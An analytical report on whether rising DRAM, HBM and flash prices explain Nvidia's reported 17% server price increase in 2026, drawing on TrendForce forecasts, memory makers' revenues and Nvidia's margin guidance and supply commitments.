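Analysts disagreed about whether Nvidia would pass higher memory costs on to customers. In February, Chu and colleagues expected Nvidia's long-term contracts and low purchase prices to shield customers from jumps in memory costs. They contrasted this with AMD's competing rack, whose assemblers buy about half of the DRAM themselves. In June, Bernstein expected Nvidia to pass the costs on, and the August notices suggest that Bernstein was closer. Morgan Stanley went further and assumed that Nvidia also profits from the memory, with a 70% margin on SOCAMMs. At that margin, a 59% rise in the cost of LPDDR alone would produce the full $1.19 million.

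Higher memory prices could account for the whole price increase even if Nvidia added no markup to them. If HBM4 rises to $53 per gigabyte, as Bernstein forecast, it adds $755,000 to the cost of a rack. LPDDR prices would have to rise by 62% from UBS's level to account for the remaining $435,000, or by about 125% for a rack with the smaller modules. If Nvidia keeps a 75% margin, a rise in HBM4 from $16.60 to about $31 per gigabyte would be enough, with no change in LPDDR prices.

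Solid-state drives could still account for some of the increase. If the $1.28 million of drives in Bernstein's estimate rose 40% in price, they would add $0.51 million, or about 7%, to a $7 million rack. The drives contain flash memory, so a builder might well call this a memory cost too.

The reported price increase is about 17% for both generations. At $10.63 per gigabyte for LPDDR and $16.60 for HBM, memory costs equal 13% of Morgan Stanley's price for a GB300 rack and 12% of its price for a full Vera Rubin rack. The GB300 uses an older kind of HBM that may cost less, but these shares are close enough that a general rise in memory prices would raise the price of both racks by similar percentages. The reported increases are therefore consistent with higher memory costs, but also with a decision by Nvidia to raise all its prices by 17%.

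## Memory prices and supply

Based on TrendForce's forecasts, ordinary DRAM cost roughly six times as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. But most of that rise came before the builders sent out their notices in August, and HBM prices change on a different schedule. Whether memory explains a 17% increase in server prices depends on how much the price of each kind still had to rise between August and early 2027.

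### DRAM contract prices

TrendForce publishes a range for each quarter's change in the contract price of conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM. The index in the table compounds the midpoints of these ranges, starting from 100 in the third quarter of 2025. The last column shows the growth in DRAM makers' combined revenue, which TrendForce calculates after each quarter ends.

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Status and date | Index | DRAM revenue, actual |
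|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Forecast, November 2025 | 148 | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast, February 2026 | 284 | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast, March 2026 | 456 | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate, October 2026 | 526 | +24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast, December 2026 | 592 | |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | Forecast, November 2026 | 637 | |

The early forecasts were much too low. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, and a month later the firm expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). The forecast for the first quarter of 2026 rose from 55–60% in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026) to 90–95% four weeks later in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply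 Upgraded* (2026). *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast 58–63% for the second quarter.

After that the forecasts held steady. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), published in July, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), published in October, give the same range for the third quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the same range for the fourth quarter as in October. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts rises of 3–8% in the second quarter of 2027 and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters.

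TrendForce attributes the figures to a "memory pricing survey". Its press releases don't give the number of companies surveyed or how it weights their answers, so the ranges reflect a specialist's judgement of the market more than a measured average. What a given buyer pays can be quite different. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) warns that results vary with the timing and structure of each contract. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, Micron's average DRAM price rose only about 17%, because it had negotiated earlier than its Korean competitors, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. (Micron's average also includes HBM.)

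Counterpoint Research's estimates for the whole DRAM market are similar to TrendForce's. Counterpoint put revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above the year before, or 4.7 times as much, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). TrendForce's four quarterly growth rates also compound to 4.7. Counterpoint found that shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce's index for conventional DRAM rose to 5.3 times its starting value over the same period. A larger rise is expected there because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, whose price rose less.

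Some published increases are larger. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, DigiTimes, 2026) reported that memory makers had signalled increases of about 30% for the third quarter. In October, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gave figures that TrendForce had taken from other reports: about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth. These would triple the price in nine months, while TrendForce's own ranges would roughly double it. A 40% rise across the market in the third quarter is hard to reconcile with that quarter's revenue growth of 24.5%, unless shipments fell.

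The higher numbers probably apply to buyers without long-term agreements. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts that limit how much suppliers can raise prices. In *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), TrendForce expected most of the increases from the third quarter onwards to fall on other customers and on extra orders outside the contracts. By December, price ceilings covered nearly half of DRAM purchases by volume.

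### HBM, LPDDR and flash memory

TrendForce explained in June that HBM contracts had not followed the quarterly price rises of 2026 because the three large makers set HBM prices once a year (*Press Center*, 2026). It therefore expected HBM prices to rise several-fold in 2027.

Nvidia began talks with memory makers on 2026 prices in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and the early 2026 prices for HBM3e were well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding*. Shortages spread in the second half of 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had raised their 2026 HBM3e prices by close to 20% before 2026 began, though it isn't clear whether the increase is measured from the early quotes or from the 2025 price.

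TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes. That is 45% to 165% more than the $16.60 per gigabyte that Bernstein gave for mid-2026. Bernstein's forecast of $53 is well above TrendForce's range.

TrendForce's mobile DRAM price series is the closest public guide to the price of the LPDDR in Nvidia's CPU modules, although phone makers may pay different prices. The drives in a rack use NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off.

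| Quarter | Mobile DRAM (LPDDR) | NAND flash, all products | Server drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | | +55–60% (forecast) | +53–58% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | | +70–75% (forecast) | |
| Q3 2026 | +8–13% | +10–15% (forecast) | +20–25% |
| Q4 2026 | Smaller rise (forecast) | +15–20% (forecast) | Faster rise than in Q3 (forecast) |
| Q1 2027 | | 0 to −5% (forecast) | |

The third-quarter figures for mobile DRAM and server drives come from TrendForce's contract price reports, *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* and *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26*. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) gives the flash forecast for early 2027 and adds that prices should fall throughout the market from the second quarter.

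Weak phone sales have freed up little LPDDR for servers. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone production kept shrinking in the fourth quarter, but phone companies still could not get as much memory as they wanted because memory makers were moving capacity to more profitable server products.

### How much of the server increase memory explains

The timing of the server price rise matches HBM pricing more closely than that of any other kind of memory. Conventional DRAM prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026, and their rise had slowed by the time of the notices. But new annual HBM prices would take effect at about the same time as the new server prices.

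The timing does not match exactly. HBM that Nvidia buys in January still has to be packaged, tested and assembled, so racks that ship in February probably contain memory bought at 2026 prices. Nvidia may be raising prices before its own costs rise, or its suppliers may have raised some prices earlier. TrendForce expects the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, faster than conventional DRAM alone. In the third quarter, conventional DRAM prices rose faster than the overall average. Buyers were therefore already receiving more expensive HBM before the end of the year, at least partly because they were switching to HBM4.

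The 2027 HBM price was still unsettled when the server builders wrote to their customers. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), dated five days before the press reports, described the price talks as stalled since the second quarter. SK Hynix wanted a higher price for HBM4, and Samsung and Micron were asking for steeper increases. The 15–17% increase must therefore be based on an expected HBM price, possibly with a safety margin.

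The forecasts allow a rough estimate of the added cost for a Vera Rubin rack with full CPU memory. The rack has 20,736 GB of HBM, and its LPDDR cost about $0.70 million at UBS's August prices. The estimate assumes that LPDDR prices rise by 21% from the third quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, in line with TrendForce's midpoints for conventional DRAM.

| | HBM4 at $24 per GB | HBM4 at $44 per GB |
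|---|---|---|
| Added cost of HBM | $0.15 million | $0.57 million |
| Added cost of LPDDR | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Together | $0.30 million | $0.72 million |
| As a share of a $7 million rack | 4% | 10% |
| Gross margin on the added cost that gives a 17% rise | 75% | 40% |

The added memory cost alone equals 25% to 60% of the $1.19 million increase in the rack's price. On these forecasts, more expensive memory explains the full 17% increase only if a company in the supply chain, most likely Nvidia, also earns a substantial margin on it. At the low end of the HBM range, the margin needed is almost exactly the one Nvidia reports for the whole company.

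Server drives could account for some of the gap. A 25% rise in drive prices in the fourth quarter would add $0.32 million to the $1.28 million of drives in Bernstein's estimate. Together with HBM at $44, that would bring the added cost to $1.04 million, or 87% of the increase, before any margin. But flash prices should stop rising in early 2027, so a builder that buys its drives then has less reason to charge more for them.

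The rise in LPDDR costs would be several times larger than in the table if customers compared the new price with a quotation from the first quarter of 2026, because conventional DRAM prices more than doubled in between. The calculation is less certain for the GB300, which uses HBM3e, because TrendForce's 2027 range is for HBM4.

### Why HBM takes memory away from everything else

Memory makers produce DRAM chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month. According to Tom's Hardware, HBM needs roughly four times the wafer area of conventional DRAM for the same capacity. HBM chips are stacked, so they need space for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one faulty chip can ruin the others.

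Suppose a memory maker processes 100 wafers a month, 20 of them for HBM and the rest for ordinary DRAM. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields four units of memory, a wafer of HBM yields one, so the maker produces 320 units of ordinary DRAM and 20 of HBM. To make 55% more HBM, or 31 units, it has to move 11 wafers from ordinary DRAM, which leaves 69. Output of ordinary DRAM then falls by 44 units to 276, a drop of 14%, in exchange for 11 more units of HBM.

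The 55% is the midpoint of TrendForce's forecast for 2027. *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), published on 4 August, forecasts that HBM shipments will grow by 50–60% and still fall short of demand, which would let memory makers keep dictating prices all year. The shortage had already led Nvidia to consider building Rubin Ultra, the GPU that follows Rubin, with stacks of eight DRAM chips instead of the planned 12. Each stack would need a third fewer chips, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more GPUs, each with less memory. Nvidia had not settled the final specification at the time.

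Scarce ordinary memory then pushes up the price of HBM as well. Counterpoint put the average DRAM price in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. HBM4 at $16.60 cost hardly more, although it takes up about four times the wafer area. A wafer of HBM therefore brought in only about a quarter as much revenue as an average wafer of DRAM. To match it, HBM would have to sell for

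4 × $15.20 = $60.80 per GB,

or $45.60 if the multiple were three. Stacking adds further costs that ordinary DRAM doesn't have.

This gives the makers a credible threat in negotiations. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* summarised TrendForce's argument that if a buyer refuses a maker's HBM price, the maker can use the capacity for ordinary DRAM and earn well on it. Even the top of TrendForce's range for 2027, $44, is more than a quarter below the $60.80 that HBM would need to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM, so increases of this size are plausible. The makers still have reasons to accept less, such as keeping Nvidia as a customer in case ordinary DRAM becomes cheap again.

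Demand for ordinary server memory is growing as well. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on CPUs. Counterpoint found that cloud companies used to install four GPUs for every CPU and now install two. TrendForce expected the supply of RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, to grow by 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs.

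### The memory makers' results and plans

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The figures below are TrendForce's, as reported by Evertiq, including in *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and cover only DRAM.

| DRAM revenue, $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Share in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 37.8% |
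| SK Hynix | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 28.7% |
| Micron | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 20.6% |
| All makers | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 100% |

Annual HBM pricing held back SK Hynix's revenue growth in the second quarter because HBM made up a larger share of its shipments than of its competitors'. Its revenue grew by 38%, while Samsung's and Micron's grew by more than 60%. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* also attributed the slower growth to the structure of SK Hynix's long-term contracts. In the third quarter, SK Hynix raised prices sharply for cloud customers, and its revenue grew by 43%, the most of the three. Micron, which had profited early from a shift to expensive server memory, grew by only 10%.

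Counterpoint expects memory makers to earn record profits in the fourth quarter and thinks Samsung could overtake SK Hynix as the largest HBM supplier in 2027, after customers responded well to its HBM4. Samsung was reportedly raising its DRAM prices by around 20% in the fourth quarter, with the largest increases for HBM and server memory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). That is at the top of TrendForce's forecast range for all DRAM, including HBM.

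TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were each adding capacity, opening new factories and moving to newer processes that fit more memory on a wafer, with Micron moving fastest. Little of this will help buyers in early 2027. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028. According to Digital Today, SK Hynix's plant in Cheongju was the only one likely to raise output in 2026, while Samsung's new line in Pyeongtaek would mostly make HBM and might not run smoothly until after 2027.

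Digital Today also cited an analysis in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that existing plans would meet only 60% of demand. According to the same analysis, output needed to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027, while Counterpoint expected growth of about 7.5%. Because 7.5 is about 60% of 12, the figure almost certainly refers to the growth in demand, not total demand. Output would then be about 8% too low after two years. A shortage of this size can still raise prices a lot, because a cloud company with billions of dollars of GPUs on order will pay almost anything for the memory it needs to use them.

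### The case that prices will ease

On 25 November, TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419 billion for flash because some cloud companies had started cutting their orders for server memory and drives. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reported that other cloud companies were quickly taking up the DRAM freed by these cuts, but not the flash. Two days later, TrendForce described a slight slowdown in DRAM purchases. According to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), suppliers were worried that changes in US policy could delay data centres and that Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies.

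Memory has also become expensive enough to strain buyers' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending would rise by 98% and then by another 50%. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $105 on things other than memory, and $297 in 2027, including only $95 on things other than memory. Their spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall by about 10% in 2027, a year when they plan to build much more. That is hard to believe, so either memory will cost less than TrendForce assumed, the companies will buy less of it, or their budgets will grow even faster.

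China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, could add supply from outside the big three. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9.5% in the second, and the company now earns more from servers than from phones. Chinese makers are planning more factories, and EconoTimes reported in November that most of the planned capacity should be available within two years. CXMT is not among Nvidia's named suppliers, so it would help mainly by serving other customers, leaving more of the big three's output for AI servers. Counterpoint found that CXMT's share fell slightly in the third quarter and expects more pressure on it as competitors ship expensive HBM4.

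Forecasts of memory supply have been wrong in both directions. Many in the industry expected a calmer 2026, with new factories, weak consumer demand and a levelling off in AI construction, according to IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (June 2026). Prices instead rose faster than ever. In March 2026, TrendForce predicted a clear shortage of flash-based server drives, with no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028, but in November it expected a surplus of flash from early 2027. DRAM makers are better protected because HBM uses so many of their wafers, but DRAM could also move into surplus if the largest cloud companies cut their orders at the same time.

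In its base case, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly each quarter, level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. At the midpoints of its forecasts, conventional DRAM would still cost about 45% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, mainly because of increases made by the end of 2026. Annual contracts would also keep HBM prices high until the next round of talks. If server prices follow memory costs, buyers can expect little relief before 2028, except on drives.

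## What Nvidia's accounts and statements show

Nvidia has not published the size of its price increase. But it reports its gross margin every quarter, and in August 2026 it forecast the margin for fiscal 2028, the first year of the new prices. These figures allow a rough estimate of how Nvidia and its customers share the higher cost of memory.

### What Nvidia said in August

On 26 August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to 26 July and forecast 74.0% for the next one, plus or minus half a percentage point. On that day's call with analysts, Kress said she expected the margin to fall to a low of 71–72% in the fourth quarter and then settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028 "as executed price increases take effect in Q1", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Huang said on the same call that Nvidia had never before given guidance a year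 in advance.

Kress blamed memory prices, citing "extreme pricing conditions". She said that the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and that she expected prices to rise further in 2027. Nine months earlier, in NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she had still said that Nvidia was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies despite rising costs.

Kress's remark about price increases is the closest thing to an official confirmation of the press reports. A contract is executed when the parties have signed it, so she most likely meant increases that Nvidia had already agreed with its customers. She must have meant Nvidia's own prices, though she didn't say so and had just been talking about the memory makers. Higher memory prices would lower Nvidia's margin, and she expected the margin to recover. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked about "your price increase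 that takes effect in Q1", and neither Kress nor Huang corrected him.

Rasgon assumed that higher prices accounted for some of the 70% revenue growth that Nvidia forecast for fiscal 2028. In his answer, Huang discussed demand, customer groups and the growing value of Nvidia's equipment in each data centre, but not pricing. If Nvidia raised all its prices by 17%, its sales volume would need to grow by 45% for revenue to grow by 70%, since 1.70 ÷ 1.17 = 1.45.

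The press reports did not specify whether the increase covers existing orders, but judging by the forecast, it probably covers a good part of them. Hyperscalers had already ordered Vera Rubin systems, and some large purchases were due to ship over several quarters, so much of what Nvidia ships in early 2027 was probably ordered before August. If those orders kept their old prices, the increase would do little for the margin at first, and Kress would have had less reason to link the margin's recovery to the first quarter.

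### The November results

On 17 November, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Its gross margin was 74.8% under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and 74.9% on its own non-GAAP measure, which leaves out some acquisition-related costs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) includes the fourth-quarter guidance.

| | August guidance | November guidance | Outcome |
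|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 revenue | $108 billion ± 2% | | $115.8 billion |
| Q3 gross margin | 74% ± 0.5 points | | 74.8% |
| Q4 revenue | | $130 billion ± 3% | Due in early 2027 |
| Q4 gross margin | 71–72% | 71–72% | Due in early 2027 |
| Fiscal 2028 revenue growth | About 70% | About 75% | |
| Fiscal 2028 gross margin | 72–73% | 72–73% | |

Revenue was 7% above the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, and the margin was above the top of its guided range. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that analysts had expected revenue of $109.1 billion and that some investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop its 70% growth forecast.

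*英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese report on the call, attributes the better margin to a favourable product mix, and Nvidia left its margin forecasts for the fourth quarter and fiscal 2028 unchanged. The better margin therefore doesn't show that the August warning was exaggerated.

Nvidia's inventory helps explain why the margin should fall only in the fourth quarter. At the end of July the company held $31.6 billion of inventory, while the goods it had sold in the previous three months had cost $24.1 billion. At that rate, the inventory would last about 17 weeks. Nvidia counts memory as a cost only when it sells the product that contains it, so memory bought in the summer would mostly affect the margin in late autumn or winter. The 17-week figure is only an average, and Nvidia was building up stock for the Vera Rubin launch.

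With a similar delay, the new annual HBM prices for 2027 would not fully affect Nvidia's costs until about May, but the higher selling prices start in February. The margin could therefore be higher early in fiscal 2028 than later in the year, although Kress gave a forecast only for the full year.

Nvidia's fourth-quarter revenue forecast is 12% above the third quarter but only 4% higher per week, because the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. The forecast shows no sign of customers rushing to take delivery before prices rise, but Nvidia could hardly have met such a rush because it was already selling all it could make.

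### Pricing statements since August

The November statements added little about the price increase. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led to "a revised pricing strategy" for fiscal 2028. This probably refers to the increases Kress mentioned in August, because a second, larger increase would normally have changed the margin forecast, unless Nvidia also expected its costs to rise further.

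刘蕊's summary of the call also says that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and, when supply is short, gives priority to those whose data centres and financing are ready. According to the summary, Nvidia is confident in its prices for the long term but may adjust them if competition changes. The summary paraphrases Kress in Chinese, so her own words may have been more guarded.

If Nvidia does charge everyone the same, a hyperscaler can't easily negotiate a smaller increase on Nvidia's part of a rack. Customers' increases would then differ mainly because of the systems they buy, as Bloomberg's report suggests, and because of the builders' own charges. Uniform pricing may still allow discounts for very large orders.

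Kress spoke again on 1 December at a UBS technology conference. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board had reinstated him ten days later. Kress, who had stood in for him, said that Nvidia's plans were "completely still intact", repeated the 75% growth forecast and said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. The account in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) contains no remark on prices or margins, but it mentions that Nvidia's quarterly report to the US securities regulator was late but nearly complete. That report usually describes purchase obligations in more detail than a press release.

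### Supply commitments

Supply commitments are purchases Nvidia has promised to make from its suppliers, including orders for parts and payments to reserve factory capacity. They don't appear as costs until Nvidia sells the goods. The total grew 40% in one quarter, from the $279 billion that Nvidia reported in August to $390 billion on 25 October.

Nvidia's forecasts give a sense of how large this is. Adding the fourth-quarter guidance to the first three quarters gives revenue of about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion, and at a margin of 72.5% the goods sold would cost Nvidia

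$741 billion × 27.5% = $204 billion.

The commitments equal nearly two years of costs at the fiscal 2028 rate. Kress said in August that the largest parts of them fell within the first three years. In November she said that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

The commitments mainly secure volume. When an analyst asked about them in August, Kress said they gave Nvidia confidence in its growth because it had already lined up the supply and capacity it needed. She didn't mention fixed prices. She also said Nvidia was working with all three large memory makers to increase capacity.

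Nvidia's margin forecast is better evidence on price. The company already had large commitments in August, yet it expected memory to become more expensive in 2027 and lowered its margin forecast. Contracts at the old prices therefore can't have covered most of the memory it needed. Other contracts may have fixed new, higher prices for some of it. Nvidia forecast its margin for a whole year to within one percentage point, which would be risky if its largest suppliers could charge whatever they liked. But it could also have based the forecast on its own estimate of memory prices.

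Part of the growth in Nvidia's commitments to $390 billion may reflect higher prices for parts, because the dollar value of a commitment depends on an assumed price, even if the contract lets the price change later. If Nvidia had $100 billion of memory on order and the expected price rose by 50%, its commitments would grow by $50 billion even if it ordered no more chips. Nvidia attributed its raised sales forecast partly to better supply, which suggests that volume grew too.

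TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall in 2028. If Nvidia has agreed to buy at fixed 2027 prices until the end of the decade, it would then pay more than the market price.

### The SK Hynix agreement

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia and SK Hynix announced an agreement that Nvidia described in its August results as a "multiyear technology partnership" to advance next-generation memory for AI data centres. Nvidia's description included no quantity or price, so it does not show whether the agreement will solve the memory problem.

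The wording suggests joint development. "Next-generation" memory would go mainly into products that come after the systems affected by the price increase. A supplier that designs memory with its largest customer can expect to sell it to that customer, so the partnership probably improves Nvidia's access to future supply. It may also include undisclosed purchase terms.

It almost certainly did not settle the price of HBM4 for 2027, since those talks were still stalled in mid-August.

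### Who pays for the memory

Take again the product that costs Nvidia 25 and sells for 100, which leaves Nvidia 75.

The old prices still apply for most or all of the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, so Nvidia pays for the more expensive memory itself. At the midpoint of its gross margin guidance, 71.5%, its costs are $28.50 per $100 of revenue, 14% more than before. On revenue of $130 billion, the fall from the third-quarter margin of 74.8% reduces gross profit by about $4.3 billion.

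In fiscal 2028 the new prices apply. If Nvidia's price rises by the reported 17% and its margin is 72.5%, the cost of the product is

117 × (1 − 0.725) = 32.2.

The cost has risen by 7.2, or 29%, while the price has risen by 17. Customers therefore pay for the whole increase in cost plus another 9.8, and Nvidia keeps 84.8 per unit, 13% more than before. The lower margin alone doesn't show this gain, because Nvidia keeps a smaller share of a larger price.

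The result depends on how much Nvidia's own prices rise. The table includes the 11.25% and 21.25% calculated earlier as alternatives to 17%.

| Nvidia's price increase | Cost at a 72.5% margin | Increase in cost | Nvidia's gross profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (75% margin) | 25.0 | | 75.0 |
| 3.4% | 28.4 | 14% | 75.0 |
| 11.25% | 30.6 | 22% | 80.7 |
| 17% | 32.2 | 29% | 84.8 |
| 21.25% | 33.3 | 33% | 87.9 |

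With a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia earns more per unit than before if its prices rise by more than 3.4%, which they very probably will. Even if costs stayed at the fourth-quarter level of 28.5 (with the price before the increase set at 100), the price would have to rise by 3.6% to bring the margin back to 72.5%, and Kress expected memory to become even more expensive. The conclusion that Nvidia at least maintains its profit per unit therefore doesn't depend on press figures.

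Forecast memory prices also make the 29% increase in cost plausible. One estimate cited earlier puts memory at about 62% of the cost of a Vera Rubin board. If this share applied to the example, memory would account for 15.5 of the original cost of 25, and its price would have to rise by 46% to add 7.2. TrendForce's forecasts imply that the memory in a full Vera Rubin rack becomes 29% to 69% more expensive between the third quarter of 2026 and early 2027. A price increase of about 17%, a margin of 72–73% and the memory forecasts are therefore consistent.

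Some of Nvidia's customers can pay the higher prices only with its help. In August, Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year to come from AI developers whose purchases it supports with its own balance sheet. By November the company had given guarantees of $118 billion, according to 刘蕊. When one of these customers has to borrow more to buy the same racks, Nvidia may bear part of the additional risk. This risk doesn't affect its gross margin unless it leads to a loss, and even then the loss would probably appear elsewhere in the accounts.

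### What the margin can hide

Nvidia's gross margin is an average across GPUs, CPUs, network equipment, graphics cards and other products, so it changes when their shares of revenue change. The calculation leaves this out because it treats Nvidia as if it sold one product.

If 20% of Nvidia's sales were systems with a 65% margin and the other 80% were products with a 77.5% margin, the average margin would be 75%. If systems grew to 40% of sales, the average would fall to 72.5%, even if no product's price or production cost changed.

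Something like this could be happening with Vera Rubin. It brought in nearly $20 billion in the third quarter, or about 18% of data centre revenue, and its share is growing quickly. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers put the new systems into operation in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. A Vera Rubin rack has more CPU memory than its predecessor, and new products often cost more to make in their first months. Nvidia doesn't publish a margin for each product, so outsiders can't separate these effects from the rise in memory prices.

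If product mix explains part of the lower margin, the cost of an unchanged product rises by less than 29%, and Nvidia earns more on it at a given price than the table shows. But Kress's explanation was about memory, so mix is unlikely to be the main reason.

The guidance may also be cautious. Companies have an incentive to give forecasts they can beat, and Nvidia beat its third-quarter margin forecast by almost a percentage point. If the fiscal 2028 margin were 75% after a 17% price increase, the cost in the example would be 29.3 and Nvidia would keep 87.8.

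### Could Nvidia have held its prices?

Bloomberg took the increase as a sign that even Nvidia could not absorb the higher cost of memory. Kress's statements partly support this. Memory cost more than Nvidia had planned for, so it could not keep both its old prices and its old margin, and it gave up its target of a margin in the mid-70% range.

But Nvidia could have afforded to keep its prices unchanged. In the example, a product that sells for 100 and costs 32.2 still has a gross margin of 68%, which is very high for a hardware company. Nvidia had operating costs of $9.2 billion in a quarter when it made $86.7 billion of gross profit. The lower margin it now expects is about the same as the 72.4% it earned in the summer of 2025, before memory prices rose most sharply.

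Nvidia would still have given up a lot of revenue by keeping the old prices. If the 17% increase applied to everything Nvidia sells, it would account for about $108 billion of the $741 billion in revenue implied for fiscal 2028. The actual amount is probably lower, since the reported increase was for servers and Nvidia also sells other products.

Nvidia also had little commercial reason to keep prices down. In August it said that customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100% in fiscal 2028, while its supply allowed about 70%, so customers wanted roughly 18% more than it could deliver. When demand exceeds supply like this, a seller can raise prices without losing many sales, whatever its costs are.

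The reported 17% price increase falls a little less than halfway between the two kinds of pass-through described earlier. If Nvidia had passed on the added cost dollar for dollar, the price would have risen to 107.2. To protect its 75% margin, it would have had to charge 128.7. At the reported increase, Nvidia's margin falls, but customers still pay for more than the added cost of memory.

Nvidia therefore seems to have passed on its higher costs by choice, rather than because it couldn't absorb them. More expensive memory gave it a reason to raise prices, but scarce supply probably let it raise them by more than its costs increased.

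## Prices observed for other servers, graphics cards and rented GPUs

In 2026 prices rose across the industry. This fits with memory being the main reason for the server increase, since higher memory costs should also raise the prices of other products that contain a lot of it, including those of Nvidia's competitors. If only Nvidia's prices had gone up, its market power would be the better explanation. However, some prices rose by more than memory costs can easily explain.

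### Racks and ordinary servers

AI server prices were rising well before the August notices. The Information interviewed rack sellers and cloud executives in July 2026 and found that many cloud providers had already raised prices for AI developers. The figures from these interviews come from a summary by 衡宇. The price of one cloud executive's racks had risen 2–3% a week for a time. At that rate, prices rise 17% in five to eight weeks. Another executive put some GB300 racks at 10–15% above their normal price. If the 17% increase comes on top of that, those racks will cost about 29–35% more than normal.

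Both figures are single buyers' impressions, and it isn't clear what the second executive counted as normal. The summary also mentions parts whose prices moved by as much as 40% in a week, and lists TSMC's wafers, chip packaging, network equipment, cooling and memory as examples. A swing that large is plausible for memory bought on the spot market but hard to believe for TSMC's wafers, which large customers usually buy under contract. The 40% figure is consistent with the weekly rise in rack prices, since a 40% increase in a part that makes up 5% of a rack's cost adds 2% to the total.

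AI server prices had already jumped in January. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, component costs were rising fast, and server makers raised prices by much more than those costs had risen to protect their margins. Some cloud operators then delayed or gave up projects. SemiAnalysis does not give percentages. If server makers did the same in August, not all of the 17% goes to Nvidia and the memory makers.

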